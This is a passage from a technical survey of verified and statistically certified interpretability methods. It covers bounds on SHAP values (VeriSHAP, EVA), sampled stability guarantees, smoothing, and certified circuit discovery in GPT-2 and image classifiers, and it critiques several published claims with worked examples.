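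At layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved that no activation in the autoencoder's reconstruction is typically off by more than 1. This guarantee is loose, because the synonyms alone can change the model's own activations by about as much. The proven limits are larger at later layers, and Ladner and Althoff think they are too large for meaningful interpretation. The attacks also found larger differences there, so the verifier's loose bounds are not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active units stay in the top 20 when the wording changes. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of single-synonym replacements.

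Certifying the whole model would require chaining the layers so that each layer's domain contains every possible output of the previous layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the domain that Ladner and Althoff can currently handle is about five times too small.

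## Bounding feature attribution scores

An attribution score is a number, so the natural certificate is an interval that provably contains its exact value. Sampling can quickly estimate a SHAP value but does not provide such an interval. *VeriSHAP*, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, uses a verifier to compute one and can narrow it to the exact value if it runs for long enough.

The SHAP value $\varphi_i$ is a weighted average of $\Delta_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the change in $v$ when feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of the other features, called a *coalition*. The weights are chosen so that, if the features are revealed one at a time in a random order, $\varphi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ appears. The simplest choice of $v(S)$ is the output when the features outside $S$ take their values from one fixed *baseline* input, such as a black image. Another common choice averages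 this output over many baselines, usually rows of a dataset.

### Why exact scores are hard to compute

Revealing all the features takes $v$ from the average output to $f(x)$, so the scores add up to the difference between the two. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) use this fact to show that computing exact scores is #P-hard for several kinds of model, because a fast way to compute them would also be a fast way to count the solutions of a logical formula. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 when a formula with 20 variables is true and 0 otherwise. If the network outputs 1 at $x$ and the scores add up to 0.25 when all inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, so the formula is true for exactly 786,432 of its 1,048,576 settings.

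Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove the converse for independent features. If we can compute the average output for any choice of feature probabilities, we can recover the scores from a modest number of these averages by solving a system of linear equations. Exact scores are therefore easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, whose averages are easy to compute, but computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression, a single neuron with an S-shaped (sigmoid) output.

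With a single baseline $z$, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(z)$, so finding their sum takes two runs of the network and no counting. Computing the individual scores is still hard, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows. The proof starts from weighted voting. In a committee whose members have 5, 5 and 1 votes, with 10 needed to pass a motion, the third member can never change the result. Deciding whether a given member is powerless in this sense is coNP-complete. Extra votes never hurt a motion, so a member is powerless exactly when the member's score is 0. A sigmoid network can approximate the vote closely enough that its exact scores reveal whether a member is powerless. When votes are whole numbers, two ReLU neurons are enough. In the example, if $t$ is the number of votes in favour, $\mathrm{relu}(t-9)-\mathrm{relu}(t-10)$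 is 1 when the motion passes and 0 when it fails.

### What a sampled estimate leaves open

Practitioners usually estimate SHAP values from a sample of coalitions or orders. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when all of its 20 features are 1. The input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, so each score is exactly $1/20$. A feature changes the output only when it comes last in the order. If we draw 20 random orders, a given feature has a 36 per cent chance of never coming last. Its estimate is then 0, and the sample shows no sign of error because every sampled change for that feature is also 0.

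A user who knows the range of the network's output can use a finite sample of coalitions to calculate an interval that contains the score with high probability. Without that range, the sample does not bound the network's output on the coalitions left out. A verifier can bound the output for all of them at once.

### Bounding a score group by group

VeriSHAP bounds the score of feature $i$ as follows:

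1. **Group the coalitions.** Start with all of them in one group. Each later group consists of the coalitions that include every feature in a set $I$ and exclude every feature in a set $E$, with the remaining features undecided.
2. **Bound the contribution in each group.** Give each feature $j$ a number $m_j$, where 1 keeps its value $x_j$ and 0 replaces it with $z_j$, so that the network receives $m_jx_j+(1-m_j)z_j$. Let the numbers for undecided features range from 0 to 1 and use bound propagation to enclose $\Delta_i$.
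3. **Weight and add.** Multiply each group's lower and upper limits by the group's weight and add up the results.
4. **Split.** Choose the group that contributes most to the width of the interval, and divide it into the coalitions that include some undecided feature and those that don't. Then return to step 2.

If $I$ has $r$ features and $I$ and $E$ have $s$ features between them, the weight of the group is

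$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, every feature in $I$ comes before feature $i$ and every feature in $E$ comes after it. It doesn't depend on the total number of features. With 60 features, the group that includes one particular feature and excludes another has $2^{57}$ coalitions, and its weight is $1/6$.

Take $f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(1,1)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$. To bound the score of feature 1, we first leave $m_2$ undecided. The output is $\mathrm{relu}(m_2)$ with feature 1 and $\mathrm{relu}(m_2-1)=0$ without it, so the contribution lies between 0 and 1. Since there is only one group, of weight 1, the first interval for the score is also $[0,1]$. Splitting on feature 2 gives two groups of weight $1/2$. Feature 1 contributes 1 if feature 2 is included and 0 if it is excluded, so the score is exactly $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=0.5$.

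The same example shows that the contribution must be constant in every group for the interval to close, not just linear, as Boetius and colleagues write. Here the contribution equals $m_2$, which is linear from the start, yet the first interval is as wide as it could be. Averaging linear bounds over the group before turning them into numbers could give a tighter interval. The weighted average of $m_2$ is $1/2$, which gives the exact score without any split.

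Computing the scores one feature at a time repeats a lot of work, so the published algorithm handles all features together. It groups all sets of features and bounds $v$ itself instead of each $\Delta_i$. Boetius and colleagues prove that bounding each feature's contribution directly gives exact scores at once for every linear model. The theorem doesn't apply to the joint algorithm that they ran, a drawback they do not discuss. For $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, feature 1 always contributes 1, so bounding its contribution gives the exact score immediately. The joint algorithm starts only with the fact that $v$ lies between 0 and 2, whether or not feature 1 is included, so its first interval for that feature's score is $[-2,2]$. It reaches exact scores only when $v$ is constant in every group. For a linear model in which every feature matters, this requires splitting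 until each of the $2^n$ sets is in its own group.

### Results on tables and images

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, a program that goes through every coalition. They explained ten inputs from each dataset, using 100 rows of data as baselines. The table gives median times in seconds. A dash means the program ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute limit. "Within 10%" means no exact score differs from the middle of its interval by more than 10 per cent of the network's output.

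| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German Credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

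VeriSHAP computed exact scores for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, 32 times as many as ExactSHAP managed. But ExactSHAP ran out of memory on the larger datasets. At the rate it achieved on German Credit, it would need about 290 seconds for $2^{25}$ coalitions, compared with 316 for VeriSHAP. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a version of ExactSHAP that used less memory could compute exact scores about as fast as VeriSHAP.

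The intervals are a clearer advance, because Sonar's $2^{60}$ coalitions are too many to enumerate, but their usefulness depends on the size of the scores. If the average output is near 0, the 60 scores for Sonar add up to roughly the network's output, so the average score is about 1.7 per cent of it. An interval of plus or minus 10 per cent of the output may not show whether such a score is positive. In a separate run on one Sonar input, VeriSHAP reached 1.13 per cent after 400 seconds, which is still wide enough to leave many features unranked.

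VeriSHAP failed to produce tight intervals on three other datasets, HepatitisC (28 features), LungCancer (56) and Online News (58). The HepatitisC network has only 16 hidden neurons, so neither the number of features nor the size of the network explains the failures. The width of the first interval is a better guide, since across the tabular networks it had a correlation of 0.96, on logarithmic scales, with the number of groups that VeriSHAP needed. A user can therefore often tell within seconds that VeriSHAP will not produce tight intervals.

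Boetius and colleagues divided an MNIST image of a 2 into an 8-by-8 grid of patches and measured how much each patch contributed to the network's score for the digit 4. With a black baseline, VeriSHAP computed all 64 attribution scores exactly in 34 seconds, although there are $2^{64}$ coalitions of patches. The researchers attribute this speed to the value function being constant across many coalitions, which the verifier detected.

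This is probably because most of an MNIST image is black. An entirely black patch is identical to its replacement, so including or excluding it changes nothing. If 21 patches contain some ink, the network can receive only $2^{21}$ different inputs, about 2.1 million. VeriSHAP took 512 rounds and, at its usual setting, splits at most 4,096 groups per round, so the maximum number of splits is also about 2.1 million. The result may therefore show that VeriSHAP can find and ignore irrelevant patches, rather than handle 64 relevant ones.

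On the Mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the network's number of weights, up to a hidden layer of 32,768 neurons. These networks solve an easy task almost perfectly and probably compute similar functions. Changing the activation function made more difference. A network with smooth tanh units took 670 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for one with ReLU units.

### Comparison with estimators

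Boetius and colleagues also ran four sampling estimators on Mushroom, Default and Auto, with larger and larger samples until the memory was full. None reached the accuracy of VeriSHAP. They repeated each estimate 100 times to measure its spread:

| Method | Mushroom | Default | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 runs | 346 s | 123 s | 351 s |
| LeverageSHAP, 100 runs | 291 s | 324 s | 314 s |
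| LinearMSR, 100 runs | 267 s | 270 s | 274 s |
| TreeMSR, 100 runs | 895 s | 132 s | 341 s |
| VeriSHAP, exact | 25 s | 133 s | 316 s |

The comparison overstates VeriSHAP's advantage. A single run of KernelSHAP takes between one and four seconds, and ten runs would give a fair idea of the spread. A user could also average the 100 runs, which would normally be more accurate than using any one of them. However, the true score can still lie outside the spread, because every run can miss the same rare coalitions. An estimator is sensible for a rough ranking of features, but VeriSHAP is worth the time when someone has to defend a particular score.

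Exact scores also let researchers test the estimators, which they had previously done on tree-based models or on networks with few features. With the average input as the baseline, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR did well on some datasets and badly on others, which earlier tests on tree-based models had not shown.

### Networks with tractable scores

For some classes of model, we can compute exact scores in polynomial time without any search. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study *tensor trains*, which store one small table of numbers for each feature. Each feature's value selects a matrix from its table, and multiplying the matrices in order gives the model's output. If the features are independent, we can find the average output by replacing each matrix with its average and multiplying once, instead of evaluating every input. The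 same multiplication can include the SHAP weights, because they depend only on a running count of the included features.

They then convert *binarized* networks, whose weights and activations are all $1$ or $-1$, into this form. A neuron in such a network is active if at least $R$ of its inputs match the signs of its weights. We can therefore read the features one at a time and keep a running count for each neuron, stopping at $R$. With $W$ neurons in a layer, there are roughly $R^W$ combinations of counts to track, which is 1,000 for three neurons and $R=10$, but $10^{50}$ for fifty neurons. Computing exact scores thus takes polynomial time if the width is fixed, however deep the network is. Limiting the depth instead doesn't help, since the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

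The restriction on the weights is essential. The voting network has only two hidden neurons, but its votes can be numbers with hundreds of digits, so a running count could take far too many values. Narrow networks with unrestricted weights are hard to verify for a similar reason, as Bournez and colleagues showed by packing many variables into one number. The theorem is useful to someone willing to train a narrow binarized network, but it offers little help with an existing ordinary network.

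### An earlier score from a verifier

VeriSHAP was not the first method to build attribution scores on bound propagation. EVA, which Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues introduce in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, scores image patches by how much they help an attacker. Let $A(B)$ be the largest lead that any rival class can gain over the predicted class when all pixels vary within a radius, and $A(B_u)$ the largest lead when patch $u$ stays fixed. A patch is important if fixing it lowers the lead a lot. Neither quantity is easy to compute, so EVA replaces both with verified upper bounds:

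$$\text{EVA}(u)=\overline{A}(B)-\overline{A}(B_u).$$

Each term is a valid bound, but their difference doesn't bound the true difference. Suppose the true lead is 2, and it falls to 0.5 if we fix patch $a$ and to 1.5 if we fix patch $b$, so patch $a$ is more important. If the verifier's upper bounds on these three values are 3, 2.5 and 1.8, EVA gives patch $a$ a score of 0.5 and patch $b$ a score of 1.2. Fel and colleagues rightly say that the method covers every perturbation in the domain, but that does not guarantee that the scores, or even their order, are correct.

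The same calculations give two real certificates. First, if $\overline{A}(B_u)$ is at most 0, no change to the other pixels can alter the prediction, so patch $u$ is a sufficient reason within the radius. Second, adversarial attacks give lower bounds $\underline{A}$, so the true drop lies between $\underline{A}(B)-\overline{A}(B_u)$ and $\overline{A}(B)-\underline{A}(B_u)$.

EVA performs well as a heuristic. One common test removes pixels in order of importance and measures how much of the predicted class's score remains, so lower is better. On MNIST, EVA scored 0.089, while the best of eight other methods scored 0.185. EVA took 1.3 seconds for 500 images, compared with 335 seconds for a method that relies on adversarial attacks. EVA's result worsened to 0.148 with interval bounds alone. The importance scores it assigns therefore depend partly on how loose the verifier's bounds are, so two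 users with different verifiers can get different explanations of the same prediction. For the much larger ImageNet network, Fel and colleagues estimate the range of activations in a late layer by sampling and apply the verifier only to the layers after it. They acknowledge that this loses the guarantee.

### Exact answers to different questions

An interval for a SHAP value depends on the choice of value function, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Marzouk and colleagues compare three in their study of the many Shapley values. The *conditional* version averages the output over the rows of data that match $x$ on the features in $S$. The *interventional* version keeps those features at their values in $x$ and takes the others from any row, matching or not. The *baseline* version also keeps the features in $S$ at their values in $x$, but takes the others from a single reference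 input.

Suppose a network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Half of the rows in the data are $(0,0)$ and the other half are $(1,1)$. At the input $(1,1)$, the exact scores are:

| Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline $(0,0)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 |

Because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, the conditional version gives half the credit to $x_2$, even though the network never uses it. That is a serious fault if the aim is to find out how the network works, though perhaps not if it is to find out which information predicts the network's decisions.

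The interventional version avoids this, but it runs the network on inputs that may never occur. Suppose that, with the same data, another network outputs 1 only when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. It outputs 0 on every row, so the conditional scores at $(1,1)$ are both 0. The interventional scores there are 0.25 and $-0.25$, and both come entirely from the network's behaviour on $(1,0)$, which is not in the data.

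The choice also determines which scores can be computed efficiently. Marzouk and colleagues show that, for decision trees and linear regression on a dataset, interventional scores take polynomial time to compute, while conditional scores are NP-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that conditional scores on a dataset are #P-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its features. VeriSHAP computes interventional and baseline scores, so its certificates don't cover conditional scores.

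The interventional score is the average of the baseline scores for individual rows, so the user still has to choose the rows. The experiments on tables used a sample of 100 rows. For a linear model, the score of feature $i$ is its weight times the difference between $x_i$ and the feature's average in the sample. If the weight and the feature's standard deviation are both 1, the score typically varies by about 0.1 from one sample of 100 rows to another. An exact score can therefore still contain sampling error, which the interval doesn't cover.

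Boetius and colleagues say they aim to compute a widely used score correctly, not to defend the axioms behind SHAP. That is still worth doing, because when two exact scores differ, the user knows that the difference comes from the definitions and not the estimator. Someone who can't justify a single baseline could compute intervals for several and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. In the table above, one such conclusion is that feature 1 never scores lower than feature 2.

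## Giving guarantees by sampling

Sampling is better suited to bounding how often a prediction stays the same than to bounding a SHAP value, because each sampled input either keeps the prediction or changes it. Sampling works even for networks far too large for a verifier, but the guarantee allows exceptions and has a small chance of being wrong.

### How many samples one explanation needs

A sampled certificate contains two probabilities. It might state, for example, that holding a set $S$ of pixels keeps the prediction for at least 90 per cent of random settings of the other pixels, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The 90 per cent describes the network. It is the threshold $\delta$ in the condition that Bassan and colleagues use for a single prediction:

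$$\Pr_{z}\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr)\ge\delta.$$

The 99.9 per cent is the test's confidence level, written $1-\alpha$. If the claim is false, the test accepts it with probability at most 0.1 per cent.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, get the sample size for a similar claim from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws. To estimate a probability to within a margin $\eta$, it is enough to take

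$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\eta^2}$$

draws. For a margin of 0.05 and 99.9 per cent confidence, that is 1,521 draws. If the prediction holds in at least 95 per cent of them, we can certify 90 per cent. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how many features it has. It does grow quickly as the margin shrinks, and a margin of 0.01 takes 38,005 draws.

Fewer draws are enough if the prediction never changes. If more than a share $\eta$ of all settings were exceptions, the chance of seeing none in $N$ draws would be below $(1-\eta)^N$. At the same confidence, 135 draws without an exception certify 95 per cent, and 688 certify 99 per cent. No sample can certify 100 per cent. An exception that occurs once in a million settings would probably go unnoticed, although an attacker might find it.

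The certificate also holds only for the distribution that was sampled. A dataset of photographs may not contain a second image that matches $x$ on even 30 pixels, so users often keep the matching pixels fixed and fill in the rest from other images or from noise. This gives the same probability as sampling images that match $x$ on those pixels only if the features are independent.

### Why a search needs a correction

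These sample sizes assume that the user fixed the explanation before drawing the samples. Suppose a search tries 1,000 sets of features, each of which really keeps the prediction 90 per cent of the time, and tests each with 60 fresh draws. Sixty draws without an exception would normally certify, with 95 per cent confidence, that a set keeps the prediction at least 95 per cent of the time. Each set has a 0.18 per cent chance of passing, but there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes and the search reports a false certificate.

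The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of candidates. It adds few draws, because the sample size depends only on the logarithm of $\alpha$. About 26,500 draws would give a margin of 0.05 for all of the roughly $10^{54}$ sets of 30 pixels in a scanned digit at once, but running the network on that many candidates is impractical.

Users can avoid the correction by searching with one sample and testing only the final explanation with another. This test again takes 1,521 draws. If it fails and they search for a different explanation, the second test counts as another attempt.

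### When fixing another feature hurts

Sampling makes it easy to test one explanation, but the test still isn't monotone, because fixing another feature can make the output less likely to stay the same. This happens with feature 1 in Marques-Silva and Huang's four-feature function at $(0,0,0,0)$. When feature 1 varies, it equals 1 half of the time, which guarantees the output 0. Fixing it at 0 removes those cases. Fixing an applicant's income can have the same effect when a bank approves a loan despite that income being low, since most other incomes would have made approval more likely.

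With all inputs equally likely and a threshold of 0.8, this misleads the deletion procedure:

| Features held at 0 | Probability that the output stays 0 |
|---|---|
| all four | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| any two of 2, 3 and 4 | 0.75 |
| any one of 2, 3 and 4 | 0.75 |
| none | 0.8125 |

Whatever order it uses, deletion frees only feature 1 and returns $\{2,3,4\}$, because freeing any other feature lowers the probability to 0.75. The certificate for $\{2,3,4\}$ is true, but the set is not subset-minimal, because the empty set also passes. Proving subset-minimality could take about a billion tests for an explanation with 30 features. Averaging over a dataset restores monotonicity, but the result no longer explains an individual prediction.

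### Explanations that survive extra features

Jin and colleagues measure how often revealing more of the input changes the prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier given only the patches selected by LIME recognises a sea turtle, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to coral reef. Their *stability rate* is the share of all possible additions of at most $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. The remaining features stay masked (set to zero).

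In tests on ImageNet photographs, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selections. The methods were harder to tell apart on RoBERTa, a language model that classified tweets.

An explanation can have a high stability rate and still fail under small additions. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and keep 49 in the explanation. There are 147 ways to add one patch and 10,731 ways to add two, so an explanation that fails whenever one patch is added can still have a stability rate of 98.6 per cent at $r=2$. They also say that a sample without exceptions certifies "hard" stability, which requires that no addition changes the prediction, but their theorem allows a share $\eta$ of exceptions. At $r=2$, one could test all 10,879 possibilities to establish whether the explanation has hard stability.

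A stable explanation may also point to the wrong class, because stability is judged against the network's prediction from the explanation alone, which can differ from its prediction for the full image.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, rule out exceptions by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier runs the original on many masked copies of the input and averages the class probabilities. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability $\lambda$. Revealing one more feature matters only in the copies that keep it, so it changes each class's average by at most $\lambda$, and the lead of the top class by at most $2\lambda$. The prediction from the explanation therefore survives the addition of up to

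$$r=\frac{g_A-g_B}{2\lambda}$$

features, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two highest averages when the classifier sees only the explanation. With $\lambda=1/4$ and averages of 0.8 and 0.1, $r$ is 1.4, so one extra feature is safe.

Xue and colleagues also avoid sampling error. They construct 64 masks so that each feature appears in exactly a fraction $\lambda$ of them, and define the smoothed classifier as the average of the network's outputs under those masks. But the certificate doesn't cover the original network, and $r$ cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. Even at $\lambda=1/8$, the limit is four of the 64 patches in each image. Smaller values of $\lambda$ allow more patches but lower the classifier's accuracy, especially for ResNet-50, an image classifier.

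Jin and colleagues say their sampled certificates are stronger than smoothed ones. The sampled certificates cover much larger additions and apply to the original network, but they allow exceptions that the smoothed certificates rule out.

Smoothing can also certify the explanation itself against small changes to the image. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) does this by averaging attributions over random inputs near the original. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a separate guarantee for each pixel. It makes many copies of the image with random noise added, and in each copy it gives every pixel a label, such as "important" or "unimportant", based on the attribution map. If a pixel gets the same label in nearly every copy, no sufficiently small change to the image can alter its majority label. For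 two labels and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the guarantee typically covers changes within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is a lower bound on the majority label's share and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.32, measured as Euclidean distance over the whole image.

### Voting on the parts of a circuit

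Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the examples used to find them, across three language tasks and three models. They resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing examples with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two of these circuits shared 56 per cent of the edges that appeared in either. The researchers tentatively suggest that this overlap should be at least 80 per cent for a circuit to be called stable.

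Certified Circuits, the method of Anani and colleagues, applies smoothing to the dataset to deal with this problem. It can use any discovery method that returns a list of components:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$, and run the discovery method on the rest.
2. Repeat this many times, 1,000 in their experiments, and count how often the circuit includes each component.
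3. Certify a component as *in* if its true inclusion rate is above a threshold $\tau$, and as *out* if its true exclusion rate is. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

The true rates are unknown, so the third step uses a statistical test with a Bonferroni correction for the number of components. With $\tau=0.95$ and 99.9 per cent overall confidence, each of the 3,840 channels of ResNet-101, a larger image classifier, needs at least 982 of the 1,000 votes to pass.

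The certificate covers up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. To see why, suppose someone edits $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, random deletion removes all the edited examples, and the discovery method receives the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion rate by at most $1-p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

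With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, the radius is 5. Five edits can lower the rate by at most 0.41, which leaves it above 0.54, but six could lower it to 0.48. Raising $\tau$ towards 1 increases the radius to at most 6. A larger radius requires deleting more of the data, which leaves less for the discovery method to use.

According to the published theorem, a component certified as in will still be certified as in after the edits, but this argument proves only that it keeps a majority of the votes. Suppose the discovery method includes a neuron unless the dataset contains one particular image. Without that image, the vote is unanimous. If someone inserts the image and $p=0.6$, as in the vision experiments, the image survives in 40 per cent of the runs. The neuron is then included in only 60 per cent of them, and the method abstains. A single edit has removed a certified neuron from the circuit,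 although the stated radius is 1.

The guarantee also does not cover components on which the method abstained, and these may enter the circuit after an edit. Anani and colleagues' claim that the whole circuit provably remains unchanged is therefore wrong. With $p=0.99$ and $\tau=0.9$, their formula gives a radius of 50, but even a component that receives every vote is guaranteed to stay certified for at most 10 edits.

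The largest radii for language models raise another problem. Anani and colleagues search for circuits using 100 prompts, and at $p=0.99$ only one prompt remains on average. In 37 per cent of the runs, none remain. If an empty dataset produced an empty circuit, no component could get more than 63 per cent of the votes, and none would be certified as in the circuit. The program must therefore handle empty datasets differently, but Anani and colleagues don't explain how. If it draws again until at least one prompt remains, the radius of 50 falls to 29 for substitutions.

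### What the certified circuits achieve

The table compares certified circuits with those that the same discovery method finds using the whole dataset. Each figure is for the circuit size with the highest accuracy. In the indirect-object task, the early language model GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "Rachel gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the story. In the later-year task, it has to give a year later than the one in the prompt.

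| Network and test data | Accuracy, ordinary → certified | Components kept, ordinary → certified |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 83% → 95% | 70% → 34% |
| ResNet-101, objects in unusual settings | 73% → 93% | 40% → 27% |
| ResNet-101, blurred images | 72% → 92% | 70% → 42% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 60% → 94% | 40% → 34% |
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 100% → 100% | 30% → 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object, harder prompts | 100% → 100% | 20% → 13% |
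| GPT-2 Small, later year | 100% → 100% | 4% → 1% |

Anani and colleagues report a relative improvement in accuracy of up to 56 per cent, on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose by 34 percentage points. For the ImageNet result, they evaluated the circuits on the same images they used to find them, so it doesn't show how the circuits perform on new data.

The gains also depend on the discovery method. The ResNet-101 figures come from a method that ranks channels by their relevance to the class. When the researchers ranked them by average activation instead, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80 to 82 per cent. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the best accuracy with certification was within about two points of the ordinary circuit's.

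Certification takes little extra computation if each example's scores don't depend on the other examples. Anani and colleagues compute the scores once and reuse them in every run, so 1,000 runs take 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary search. Simple majority voting on the same runs gives lower accuracy, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves.

The certificate shows only that the vote on a component does not depend on a few examples, not that the circuit matches the network. The accuracy measure for images is weak evidence of a match because it tests each circuit only on pictures assigned to its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 per cent.

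Results on ImageNet-O make this a serious concern. Anani and colleagues describe the dataset as a collection of objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. The certified circuits score 98 per cent on it, so they nearly always assign the expected class to pictures that don't show that class. The whole network does so for 81 per cent of the pictures. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how far it favours its own class regardless of the image.

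The evidence for GPT-2 Small is better. For each task in the table, the whole model and the circuit both answer all 100 test prompts correctly, so they always agree. If the researchers had fixed the circuit before seeing these prompts, this agreement would show, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that the two disagree on at most 6.7 per cent of similar prompts. But they chose the circuit size using the same prompts, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

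### Testing circuits in language models

Language models are too large for the proofs of faithfulness that Hadad and colleagues give, so researchers test the models' circuits statistically. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares a circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of all such random circuits. The published circuits for the indirect-object and later-year tasks passed even when the random circuits were 90 per cent as large as the whole model.

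They failed three stricter tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it destroys the ability, and whether every edge matters. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's edges and half of the later-year circuit's without making either noticeably less faithful. Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The first checks only whether the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often, so a circuit that is far overconfident on half the prompts and far underconfident on the rest would pass. The test for unnecessary edges treats each edge as necessary unless the data show otherwise. The Bonferroni correction makes this test easier to pass, because the more edges a circuit has, the stronger the evidence needed to call any one unnecessary.

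Testing edges one at a time also misses groups of edges that could be removed together. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour relies on fewer edges. For 19 of the resulting circuits, the researchers could test every subset of edges, 5,952 in all. In the worst case, the search had kept 12 edges when three were enough. Exhaustive tests need no statistics to determine whether a circuit is minimal, but their results hold only for the prompts used.

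*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and reports intervals along with its estimates. The whole model's margin in favour of the right label is 0.55. Keeping only a circuit of 79 attention heads, the components that move information between words, lowers this margin by 0.28, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.50. Keeping only a random set of about the same size lowers it by 0.65. The circuit does much better than the random set but doesn't reproduce the whole behaviour.

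The paper calls a larger circuit of 189 heads complete within the layers it covers. This circuit's margin is 0.89, which is 0.34 above the model's. The smaller circuit's margin is below the model's, but by less than 0.34. Because the larger circuit performs the task better than the model, it does not faithfully reflect how well the model performs it.

Beating a random circuit isn't always enough, because a method may find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social reasoning in a dead fish. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of the model's activations appeared to correlate with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of correlations tested removes this error. Other effects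 still exceed chance but are no larger than in a network with random weights, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on such networks for comparison.

More data won't help if several explanations fit equally well. For the later-year task on a small Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed the search settings and found two different circuits. One had 10 edges and disagreed with the model on 20 per cent of the inputs, and the other had 28 edges and disagreed on 19 per cent. Their reported overlap implies that they shared only three edges. Each circuit could still be stable under resampling if its own search settings were kept.

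A dataset can also mix several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average scores over all examples and return one circuit, without checking that the model handles every example in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of them. If half of the prompts used one mechanism and half used another, a threshold of 90 per cent would drop the components specific to either. Certified Circuits could drop them too when deletion leaves about one prompt per run. The remaining components would be very stable but might be unable to perform the task.

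## Proving a lower bound on accuracy from an account of the mechanism

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove something about its performance without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this idea to grade explanations. They turn an explanation of a network's mechanism into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. An explanation is better if its proof is shorter and the number is closer to the true accuracy.

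### Length, tightness and the worst case

The theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[f(l,\mathcal M(t))\bigr]\ \ge\ b,$$

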